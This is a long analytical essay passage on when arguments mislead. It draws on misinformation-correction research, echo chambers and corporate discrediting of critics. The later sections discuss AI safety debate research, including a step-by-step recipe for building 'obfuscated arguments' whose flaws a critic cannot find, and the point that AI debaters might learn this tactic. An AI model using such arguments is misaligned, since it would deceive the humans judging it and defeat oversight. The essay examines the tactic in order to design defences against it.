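Criticism can even strengthen an echo chamber. In Nguyen's example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of all outsiders and will make them deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders do deny it, the followers see the leader's prediction come true and trust the leader more. A careful follower wouldn't, because outsiders would deny the ghosts just as firmly if there weren't any. Something similar happened with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child sex-trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. A believer went there with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the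 police. Other believers on his online forum concluded that he was a paid actor.

Producing evidence only partly solves the problem, because most evidence also depends on trust. Nguyen points out that even a climate scientist who has drilled ice in the Arctic relies on statisticians, chemists and programmers to interpret it. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia, 2026) uses a formal model to show that people who share all their evidence can still rationally move further apart if they disagree about how much that kind of evidence is worth. A persuader therefore first has to bring those background assumptions closer together. The bank adviser might do better to start with why the teacher distrusts banks.

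### Experiments on advance warnings

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied how to protect people's beliefs from later attack. He called his method *inoculation* because it exposes people to a weak form of the attack. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. The researcher first warns people that someone may challenge their belief, then shows them some opposing arguments with refutations. The protection can last for weeks or months.

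Unlike the salesman's warning, an inoculation includes reasons that the listener can assess. But the belief it protects doesn't have to be true. McGuire used beliefs that his participants had hardly ever heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend yearly X-rays for everyone.

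Inoculation may also make people suspicious of true claims. In *Bad News*, an online game based on McGuire's theory, players learn the tricks of misinformation by producing fake news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of this game and similar ones and found that players had become more willing to call any news item false, without getting better at telling true items from false ones. Such training would lower both b and g, the shares of bad and good arguments that a critic can overturn.

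Inoculation can also be weakened by a warning given in advance. In 2013, John Banas and Gregory Miller showed people part of a film claiming that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. Inoculating viewers beforehand made them more resistant to the film, but it worked less well if the researchers had first warned them about inoculation.

Lawyers use a related tactic called *stealing thunder*, in which they reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in mock trials in 1993 and found that the fact did less harm, apparently because the tactic made the lawyer's side seem more credible. In a later study, the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. A critic may therefore be able to overcome a warning by talking about it.

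Experiments that discredit a source usually do so after the source has spoken. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 Americans five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms. Some participants then read a gynaecologist's statement that this was false. Others read only that the researcher had failed to disclose funding from the drug's maker, and a third group read both. Revealing the conflict of interest made people rely less on the claim. A direct correction worked better, and the combination worked best.

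The participants could not check the funding story, so an invented one would presumably have worked too, even against a researcher who was right. But the study may overstate the effect, because readers of every version of the challenge were also told to disregard the original claim. Ecker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which accusing a scientist of dishonesty reduced belief in the scientist's claims, but accusing the scientist of incompetence did not.

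If distrust of a critic always blocked criticism, official corrections should fail with people who distrust officials. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (2024), with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each read an article making one of six false claims about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a warning about misleading techniques beforehand (a *prebunk*), some a correction afterwards (a *debunk*), and some neither. Half of the prebunks and debunks named the European Commission as their source.

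Both methods roughly halved the odds that people would strongly agree with the false claim, and debunks did slightly better. Naming the Commission made no overall difference. Among people with little trust in the EU, it made debunks less effective at reducing the article's credibility. But Bruns and colleagues measured trust only at the end, and the result didn't hold up under a stricter statistical check. Ordinary distrust seems to weaken a critic much less than the cult example suggests, but nobody in the study had told participants to expect the Commission to lie. All six claims were also false, so the results don't show how the same warnings would affect belief in a true claim.

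### Two companies that discredited their critics

In the early 1990s, the tobacco company Philip Morris was worried about an unpublished study of lung cancer in European non-smokers who lived or worked with smokers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, was running the study. In 2000, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz used the industry's internal documents to show that the company had planned to undercut the research, pay for rival studies and influence press coverage. The agency's study cost about $2 million over ten years, and Philip Morris planned to spend that much on its response in a single year. The company also funded a group called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which campaigned against "junk science" in general and so could cast doubt on health researchers without seeming to defend cigarettes.

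In March 1998, a British newspaper announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer, based on a study that would not appear in a journal for months. The study had actually found a 16% higher risk of lung cancer among people married to smokers. That was consistent with earlier research, although this study alone couldn't rule out chance. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades, including about second-hand smoke, whose dangers they had acknowledged internally.

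The documents are public, so readers can check Glantz's account of their contents, even if his years of campaigning against smoking make them sceptical of it.

The German payments company Wirecard was ready to accuse its critics of working with short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. In January 2019, the *Financial Times* reported suspicions of forged contracts at the company's Singapore office. Wirecard denied the report and accused the newspaper of colluding with short sellers. In February, the German financial regulator BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard shares for two months. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers, alleging market manipulation.

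The journalists were right. In June 2020, Wirecard's auditor refused to approve its accounts because €1.9 billion was missing. The company admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency within days. Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September.

Investors looking for a stronger trusted judge would naturally have chosen the regulator, BaFin, but BaFin had turned on the critics. Its suspicion wasn't absurd, since short sellers do gain from bad news, and an investor in 2019 could reasonably have thought its warning was fair. The missing money finally settled the matter, and investors could believe it was missing without trusting the journalists.

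### Poisoning or fair warning?

An obvious first test is whether the attack on the critic is relevant. Scientific American gives the example of reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist before they have formed an opinion of his new film. The reminder is unfair because his religion has nothing to do with his acting. Walton accepts a personal attack if it is relevant to the conclusion. *Poisoning the Well and Epistemic Privilege* (2010) considers relevance in a debate about affirmative action on a South African campus, and concludes that a broad fact such as race or gender is never enough on its own to question someone's fitness to take part. But relevance doesn't settle the hardest cases, where the critic has a real and relevant interest, as a bank does in keeping deposits and short sellers do in seeing share prices fall.

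It also helps to ask how many critics the warning discredits. "This adviser earns a commission if you stay" leaves the teacher free to ask someone else. "Everyone who doubts the scheme is in the banks' pocket" rules out every critic, and if the teacher takes a good reply as a sign of the critic's cunning, no reply can succeed. Even a warning this broad doesn't prove deceit. Nguyen notes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around them. The form of a warning can make us suspicious of it, but to know whether it is fair we have to find out whether it is true.

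### Asking what the judge would have decided without the warning

The definition could get around the problem by leaving the warning out. Write w for the warning. The original test compares J(a, w), the verdict after the argument and the warning, with J(a, w, c), the verdict after the critic has replied as well. The repaired test uses J(a, c) instead:

*a misleads J if there is a reply c such that J(a, c) ≠ J(a, w).*

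This gives the right result for the savings scheme. Without the salesman's remark about banks, the teacher would have listened to the adviser and kept her money.

The repaired test fails when the warning is fair. Suppose the teacher's daughter tells her that her savings are safe where they are, but that a thief may ring, claim to be from the bank's fraud team and ask her to move them. The thief rings with a convincing story, and the teacher hangs up. Without the warning, she would have moved the money, so the repaired test wrongly counts the daughter's advice as misleading, which the original test did not.

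A better fix is to postpone the warning. The first arguer may attack the critic only after the critic has spoken, and the critic may then answer. When the thief rings, the daughter tells her mother to phone the number on her bank card. The bank says it never called, and the thief has no good answer to that. When the salesman says that banks always attack their rivals, the adviser can produce the scheme's bank statements.

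This helps only if the judge treats a late accusation more critically than an early one. Begby points out that people can also discredit a critic afterwards by saying, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" If that works just as well, somebody else has to test the accusation. The teacher might listen to a former colleague who lost her savings in the same scheme and has no connection with any bank, unless the salesman has discredited everyone.

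Nobody can hear the same critic for the first time both with and without the warning, but researchers could compare groups. Suppose 60 out of 100 people give up the scheme after hearing the adviser, but only 15 out of 100 do if they heard the warning first. The warning has prevented about 45 reversals. To test whether the warning was fair, researchers would also need to try it with dishonest critics. A fair warning should protect people from the thief without making them much less likely to believe the adviser. As with b and g, researchers can measure this only where they have ground truth.

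The repair is hardest to apply to someone who grew up in an echo chamber, because there is no single warning to leave out. Nguyen thinks such a person would need a "social epistemic reboot", suspending all their beliefs and starting again with equal trust in everyone. That would undo the effect of who spoke first, but a person without any of their old beliefs is arguably no longer the same judge.

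Nguyen's example of a real escape is Derek Black, the child of a neo-Nazi, who became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. Most people at Black's college shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to his Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust him and eventually left the movement, then took years to build a new view of the world. The arguments Black grew up with count as misleading if a critic may take that long to expose them, but probably wouldn't if the critic had only an hour's debate.

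## What if a person accepts the correction and is still influenced?

The retired teacher never believed the bank's adviser. In many laboratory experiments, people do take in what the critic says and can repeat it accurately, but they still reason as though the original claim were true. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. The effect is a problem for the critic-based definition because a judge can give up a verdict and still keep some of the beliefs that came with it.

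### A fire in a stationery warehouse

The standard experiment uses a story about a warehouse fire, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert adapted from earlier researchers and made famous in a 1994 article. Their *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) reported two versions of the experiment. Students read 13 or more short messages from the fire investigation. They read early on that a closet near a short circuit contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty.

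The students then answered factual questions about the messages and inference questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The messages never answered that directly, so readers had to answer from what they believed about the fire. The researchers counted answers that blamed the paint, the gas or careless storage. The first version had 61 students in three groups.

| What the messages said about the paint and gas | Average number of answers blaming them |
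|---|---|
| They were in the closet (never corrected) | 3.88 |
| They were in the closet (later corrected) | 3.40 |
| They were in a shop across the street, and the closet was empty | 1.13 |

The small difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, although 80% of the corrected group recalled the correction. The third group provides the *never-exposed baseline*, which is how people judge without having heard the false claim. These students had also read about paint and gas, and 80% of them remembered what the shop sold, but they seldom used it to explain the fire. So the false claim influenced people because it gave a cause for the fire, and not just because it mentioned paint and gas.

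When the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. The rest blamed things like faulty wiring or arson, or left the answer blank. If we treat that answer as the verdict, a critic had hardly anything to reverse. The false claim showed up when students explained the fumes and the explosions.

### Why a denial leaves a gap

There are two main explanations, and both could be right. According to the *retrieval-failure account*, people store the claim and the correction side by side. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, but remembering the correction takes effort and sometimes fails.

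According to the *model-updating account*, people build a mental model of an event as they read, linking causes to effects. The gas cylinders explain the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire. Removing the cylinders from the model would leave these effects unexplained, so readers update it only partly.

If the model-updating account is right, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 more students, telling some of them that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

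| What students read | Answers blaming paint and gas | Answers blaming arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty", then the rags | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Closet empty from the start, then the rags | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone had almost no effect, even though 95% of the students who read only the denial recalled it. When students also read about the rags, their answers were close to those of students who had never heard the false claim. But they still mentioned the paint and gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times for students who had never heard the claim.

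The definition depends on whether *some* reply could reverse the verdict, so a fair test has to use the critic's best reply. An experiment in which the critic offers only a bare denial may underestimate b, the share of bad arguments that a critic can overturn. But a critic can often prove that an explanation is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, an inspector may find that the closet was empty without knowing who or what started the fire.

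Other additions to a denial may not help. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) gave 365 people the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but also explaining that the original claim was a lie or an honest mistake made no detectable difference. Knowing why someone made a false claim about the closet still leaves the explosions unexplained.

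An earlier experiment fits the model-updating account less well. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) included a group who never read the false claim and saw only its correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. These people had no chance to build a model of the fire around the gas cylinders, yet they mentioned the paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. The same thing happened when another 166 people chose between ready-made answers. Perhaps readers searched their memories for anything that might explode and remembered the cylinders but not the context. The result also means that a critic who denies a false idea can introduce it to someone who has never heard it.

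### Learning too late who was speaking

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to measure the mental model itself. They had 435 people in the UK read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in a river. One man, the *informant*, said a pharmaceutical company had dumped toxic waste. Another, the *retractor*, later said there was no evidence of this and that the company was not to blame.

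The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, with eight groups. The informant and the retractor were each either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading people. Half the participants learned this about each man just before reading his statement, and the other half only after reading it and answering questions about what they thought had happened. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating statements such as one that the company should take responsibility.

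Among people who knew the sources in advance, a credible informant strengthened the accusation's influence and a credible retractor weakened it. The two effects were about the same size (0.35 and −0.32 on a standardised scale, where 0 means no effect). Among people who learned about the sources afterwards, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither detectably different from zero.

The likely reason is that readers had already used the accusation to understand the story and didn't revise that understanding when they learned that the accusation came from an unreliable blogger. If people were influenced only because they failed to retrieve the correction, learning about the blogger late should still have made some difference, because everyone received this information long before the final ratings. Hey and colleagues acknowledge that people in the late groups may have forgotten it, though they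 think that's unlikely.

Some results fit neither account well. Among people who knew the sources in advance, the retractor's credibility affected the final ratings more than its effect on the measured mental model could explain. Their understanding of the event before the retraction also predicted the final ratings about as well as their updated understanding did. They seem to have kept and used both versions.

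Before people knew who the informant was, they relied on the accusation about as much as if a credible journalist had made it. So a deceiver with a bad record may do better to stay anonymous, and a critic who exposes that record later may be too late. Timing also matters for attacks on critics, which may be partly why the salesman discredited the bank before its adviser could speak.

Late exposure did work in Ecker and colleagues' experiment with the menopause drug, though, perhaps because the instruction to disregard the claim connected the bad source to what it had said. Hey and colleagues similarly suggest that repeating the claim when revealing its source might help people revise their views of both together, but they haven't tested this.

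Everyone in the main part of the study read both the accusation and the retraction. The results therefore show what strengthens or weakens the accusation's influence, but not how far it leaves people from where they would be if they had never read it.

### How much does a correction undo?

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. Meta-analyses of corrections report effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

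*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 effect sizes from 6,878 people. Hearing misinformation had a very large effect on belief (d between 2.41 and 3.08, depending on the comparison). Correcting it also had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33), but the misinformation still had a large effect afterwards (0.75 to 1.06). This remaining effect was stronger when people had come up with their own reasons to believe the false claim, which is a problem for judges like Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis also found that corrections, on average, don't fully remove the influence of misinformation.

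A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín found that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from averaging two different things.

The disagreement is really about which comparison to make. Write J₀ for the verdict of someone who never heard the argument. As before, J(a) is the verdict after the argument and J(a, c) the verdict after the critic has replied. If the argument raises belief, then

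*correction effect = J(a) − J(a, c)*

*persistence effect = J(a, c) − J₀.*

Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects. Suppose an article raises someone's belief in a false claim from 20% to 60%, and a correction brings it down to 40%. The correction effect is +20 points, the persistence effect counts as −20, and the average is zero, although the correction reversed half of the increase. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing.

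People cite several different figures from the 2023 meta-analysis, partly because Chan and Albarracín later corrected mistakes in coding the effect sizes.

| Figure (d) | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | Both effects averaged, as first published (205 effect sizes) |
| 0.11 | Both effects averaged, after the authors' corrections (245 effect sizes) |
| 0.39 | The correction effect alone, as the authors calculate it |
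| 0.48 | The correction effect alone, as Simmons calculates it |
| −0.39 | The persistence effect alone, as Simmons calculates it |

The preprint of *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation* quotes the original 0.19, and the published version quotes 0.11. Neither average differs detectably from zero, but both separate effects do. The gap between 0.39 and 0.48 comes from different assumptions about whether results from the same study are independent. The arithmetic isn't the main problem either, since Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original data and code and confirmed the main results, though they found some discrepancies in further checks.

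Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say they never claimed corrections had no effect. By "debunking" they meant eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it. They also point out that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so averaging let them use all the data for their main aim, studying what makes corrections work better. The two sides also disagree about how other researchers had read the result. Among 52 papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that cited it as evidence that corrections don't work, while Chan and Albarracín counted six.

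Another of their arguments concerns unpublished studies. The correction effects looked as if researchers had left disappointing corrections unpublished, and the persistence effects looked as if they had left findings of weak persistence unpublished. The results looked more balanced when combined, but opposite biases can cancel out while both remain, and a balanced average can still be hard to interpret. Chan and Albarracín say a negative average would mean that corrections had backfired. But if misinformation raised belief from 20% to 60% and a correction lowered it to 50%, the average would be −10 points even though the correction had helped.

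Butler and colleagues have the stronger case. Corrections of false claims about science reduce belief by a small to medium amount, but some of the influence remains. The averages for these two effects come largely from different experiments, so we can't divide one by the other to find what share of the damage a typical correction undoes.

*Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that people at first update their beliefs very well after a correction, but the change rarely lasts, and people who forget the correction are more likely to return to the false belief. So a reversal can fade even if it is stable in the sense used so far, because the first arguer has no answer to the critic.

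### Is it always a mistake?

A person can remember a correction without believing it. A reader of the warehouse story may know that a later message said the closet was empty and still wonder why anyone reported paint and gas there. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that if a correction doesn't explain the original report, people may be unsure whether the correction is any more reliable. Some readers may also knowingly repeat the retracted claim because they have been asked what caused the explosions and have no better answer. Counting references to gas cylinders doesn't distinguish these readers from those who have forgotten the correction.

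Some lasting influence is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company polluted a river, which is odds of 1 to 4. A careful journalist accuses the company, and the reader thinks such an accusation is four times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent. The odds rise to 1 to 1. A blogger then denies the accusation, and the reader thinks this denial is only twice as likely if the company is innocent as if it is guilty. The odds fall to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The reader is right to end up above 20%, because the denial was weaker evidence than the accusation.

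Participants in Hey and colleagues' study behaved roughly like this when they knew the sources in advance, giving more weight to credible speakers on both sides. Those who learned about the sources late did not. Ignoring a blogger's bad record just because they learned about it a few minutes later is harder to defend.

### Two tests for one letter

Under the critic-based definition, the test is whether the critic would reverse the person's verdict. Another possible test is whether the person, once corrected, judges as if they had never heard the argument. Imagine a charity trustee who receives a letter saying that the treasurer stole £2,000. A critic then produces bank records showing that the letter's author misread a trustee-approved transfer to the charity's own savings account, and the trustee accepts this.

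| Question | Never saw the letter | Saw the letter | Saw the letter, then the bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the treasurer stole the money? | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| How likely is it that the treasurer can be trusted with the accounts next year? | 85% | 15% | 40% |

The critic reverses the verdict on the theft, so the letter was misleading. The trustee is also only 5 points from the never-exposed baseline, so the records undid 65 of the 70 points of damage, or 93%.

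On the second question, however, the verdict doesn't reverse, because the trustee's trust in the treasurer rises only from 15% to 40%, still below 50%. If the critic has no better reply, the letter does not count as misleading about next year's accounts, even though the critic exposed its only error and the trustee accepted the correction. The never-exposed test does detect the problem, because the trustee is still 45 points below the baseline. The records restored only 25 of the 70 points lost, or 36%.

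The never-exposed test would be a bad replacement for the definition, though, because it doesn't distinguish misleading arguments from informative ones. If the treasurer had stolen the money and the bank records proved it, the trustee would rightly end up far from the baseline too. The test makes sense only after a critic has shown that the argument gives no support to its conclusion. Even then, the gap may be in a helpful direction. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people believed the conspiracy theory less after the AI correction than they had before anyone argued for it.

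What the baseline group has heard also matters. The bank records might reassure a trustee who never saw the letter, or make them wonder why anyone was checking up on the treasurer. Results from Connor Desai and Reimers' correction-only group suggest that the second reaction is a real possibility. To separate the letter's influence from the critic's, researchers would need another group who saw the records but not the letter.

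The two tests work best together. Similarly, *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) used two baseline groups to test both whether a correction worked and whether it removed the influence completely. Someone using the critic-based definition could still use the reversal test to decide whether an argument is misleading, then report what share of the damage the best reply undoes.

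They would also have to ask about more than the official verdict, with questions like the ones about fumes and explosions in the warehouse experiments. But nobody can list every judgment an argument might affect. For example, a year later the trustee may check the treasurer's expenses more carefully than anyone else's without remembering why.

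## When is a flaw harder to find than to plant?

The critic who cleared the charity's treasurer only had to look at some bank records. Other flaws are much harder to find, and an argument whose flaw nobody can find may never cause a reversal, however bad it is.

In Irving and colleagues' debate about counting primes, the critic can easily find the error by repeatedly choosing a half of the range with a wrong count until only one number is in dispute. This works only because the critic can count primes too. For numbers of up to n binary digits, the best method the researchers knew of takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is roughly a thousand for numbers up to a million but about 10³⁰ for numbers of 200 binary digits. No computer could finish that many, so the critic would have no idea whether the first arguer's total was right. In a more troubling case, the critic knows that the argument is wrong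 and still can't find the mistake.

### A false claim about RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company made by multiplying two secret primes, as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody has published the two primes, but a quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, imagined an arguer who nevertheless claims that it has no prime factors and gives this argument:

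1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The arguer picks X so that, as far as anyone can tell, either claim is equally likely to be the false one. (Strictly, "above X" should mean between X and the number's square root, because exactly one of the two primes is smaller than the square root.)

The critic has run the quick test and knows that one of the claims is false, but can't reliably tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find the secret prime in about 1,000 halvings, and nobody knows how to do that. If the critic guesses which half contains the mistake, the arguer splits that half again, and after ten guesses the chance that all of them were right is only 1 in 1,024.

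Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Such an argument meets these conditions:

- A small number of false steps is enough to ruin it.
- It has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find a false one.
- Both arguers know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are.

The last condition removes the usual benefit of an evenly matched opponent, because here the first arguer doesn't know where the flaw is either.

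Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA argument would fool a judge for long. The honest side could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so failing to find one means very little. They were more worried about arguments on ordinary subjects, where the judge has no such warning.

### How people built such arguments about physics

They had people debate physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had answered five reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The debaters supported their answers by breaking the question into smaller ones. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Barnes illustrates this with the holiday question, which breaks down into questions such as which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost and whether the passport is ready.

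As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest arguer could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. Their recipe goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would support your answer if people accepted it, and that an honest arguer might plausibly make it.
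4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither arguer can settle. The dishonest arguer defends F by claiming "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false, and the second if A is true, because the second then leads from a truth to a falsehood. The arguer can split both claims again in the same way, using new uncertain statements. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 14 rounds of splitting, there are 16,384 claims and only one is false.

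The arguer never has to write all of these down, because the arguer splits a claim in two only when the critic challenges it. Fourteen challenges therefore require just 28 short statements. A critic who has to guess each time will reach the false claim in only one debate out of 16,384.

Barnes and Christiano published several of these arguments, which shows that people can build them. But they didn't measure how often the tactic fools a judge, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their work doesn't show how common or effective such arguments would be. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that AI models trained to win debates might come to use the tactic, since people came up with it without being told to.

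### Why a sound argument can look the same

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is false, which ruins the conclusion. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 5,000 to have an even chance.

Finding no mistake in 100 steps is hardly reassuring. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be perfect or to contain one false step, checking those steps lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 49.7%.

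An honest arguer with a correct argument of 10,000 steps has the same difficulty. Every step the judge checks is right, but almost every step in the obfuscated argument is right too. In both cases, the arguer says that a mistake is unlikely and the critic says that there must be one somewhere, so a dishonest critic can attack a sound proof in the same words that an honest critic would use against an obfuscated one.

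Barnes and Christiano looked for a sign that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't give the arguer's real reason for believing the answer, but an honest expert's explanation often doesn't either. A physicist may see the answer at once after years of similar problems, and then have to replace that intuition with dozens of steps that a layperson can follow. Because honest explanations can need so many steps, length isn't a reliable sign either. The researchers wrote out less than half of some honest physics arguments and already had about 30 claims for each. To side with the honest arguer, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. Even if each of 60 independent claims is 99% likely to be true, there is only a 55% chance that all of them are.

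This is a problem for a definition based on reversals, because the critic's success or failure is almost no evidence about which arguments are bad. If the judge trusts long arguments until somebody points to a mistake, critics can't overturn even the bad ones, while if the judge distrusts them whenever a critic says there must be a mistake, critics can overturn good and bad ones alike.

### What a critic could do, and what a critic could afford to do

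The plain-words definition calls an argument misleading if a competent critic *could* reverse the verdict. A critic who named one of the secret primes would defeat the RSA argument immediately, because the judge could check it by division. If "could" covers every possible reply, the argument is misleading. If it covers only replies that somebody could find with existing computers, a critic can't refute either claim directly and has to prove the opposite conclusion instead, for example by explaining the quick test.

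A critic can rebut a flawed argument by proving the opposite conclusion when the proof is short. In the physics debates, though, the case for the right answer was often as long and delicate as the case for the wrong one. Both sides can then know that an argument is wrong while no critic available in practice could expose it, so it does not count as misleading under the definition.

An exact definition therefore needs a budget. Write C(t) for the replies that a critic can find with resources t, such as a certain number of hours or a certain amount of computing power. Then

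*a misleads J at budget t if there is a reply c in C(t) such that, for every answer r the first arguer could find with the same budget, J(a, c, r) ≠ J(a).*

With this version, an argument can become misleading when computers get faster, even if the argument and the judge stay the same. The practical solution is to report the budget with the result, as in "no critic overturned this in 40 hours", without treating a failure to overturn the argument as proof that it is sound.

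The judge's own effort needn't be the problem. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit document, the judge needs to read about 20 bits. Fewer wouldn't be enough, because a judge who uses each bit to choose where to look next can reach only about a million places in 20 readings. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three readings. For any question that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length.

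But this measure counts only what the judge reads. The debate can be enormously long, and the arguers have unlimited computing power, as in the PSPACE theorem, so a critic could factor RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of arguers with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Questioning a saved copy

Some evasive arguments are easier to deal with. Suppose an arguer says that a bridge is "sound". When the critic mentions rust, the arguer says that "sound" meant strong enough for traffic. When the critic later mentions heavy lorries, the arguer says that the word meant free of rust.

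*Cross-examination* prevents this trick. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the idea, which came out of work at OpenAI in 2019. Whenever an AI arguer makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the arguer, and the critic can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. An arguer must either settle all the details in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. In debates between people, a teammate who has read only the earlier part can take the copy's place.

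This doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the arguer can be clear and consistent about every step. A saved copy of the arguer would state that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, but couldn't identify which claim was false.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a more ambitious use of copies, in which the critic tests whether the arguer can answer questions of this kind. The critic secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them and gives the result to a fresh copy of the arguer. If the copy confidently says that there is no factor in a range where the critic has put one, the critic can prove that the copy is claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

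A commenter objected that the copy could just answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the arguer only if the planted problems were as hard as the original one, and that nobody yet knew how to state that condition usefully. For some puzzles, the critic can't plant a solution. Bitcoin miners, for example, search for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a rare kind of output, and creating such a puzzle with its answer is as hard as solving one.

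### Writing out every step

A critic can find the flaw in a long argument if the first arguer has to write out the whole thing in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, based a form of debate on this:

1. Alice, the first arguer, writes down every step behind her answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads all of it and points to a step that he says is wrong.
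3. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

If an argument has 10,000 steps, Bob checks all of them and the judge checks one. Bob is an AI model that predicts what a person would say about each step, so his checking takes no human time. The honest side needs only slightly more computing power than solving the problem takes, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The RSA argument fails under these rules because Alice would have to write out checks for more possible factors than there are atoms in the universe.

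People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version lets Alice state probabilities. Suppose she reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study because she thinks 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This works only if small errors in these probabilities can't change the final conclusion much. With the values used in the published proof, settling a single disputed step takes about 20 million human answers, even when the conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual judgments. That number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but a practical version would need far fewer.

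The main drawback is that somebody has to write out the complete argument. For a computer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. When a commenter suggested full written arguments to Barnes and Christiano, the reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down. An AI model might learn a quick and reliable rule of thumb from its training data, but a justification that people could check might be as long as the data itself.

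### Letting the critic spread the doubt

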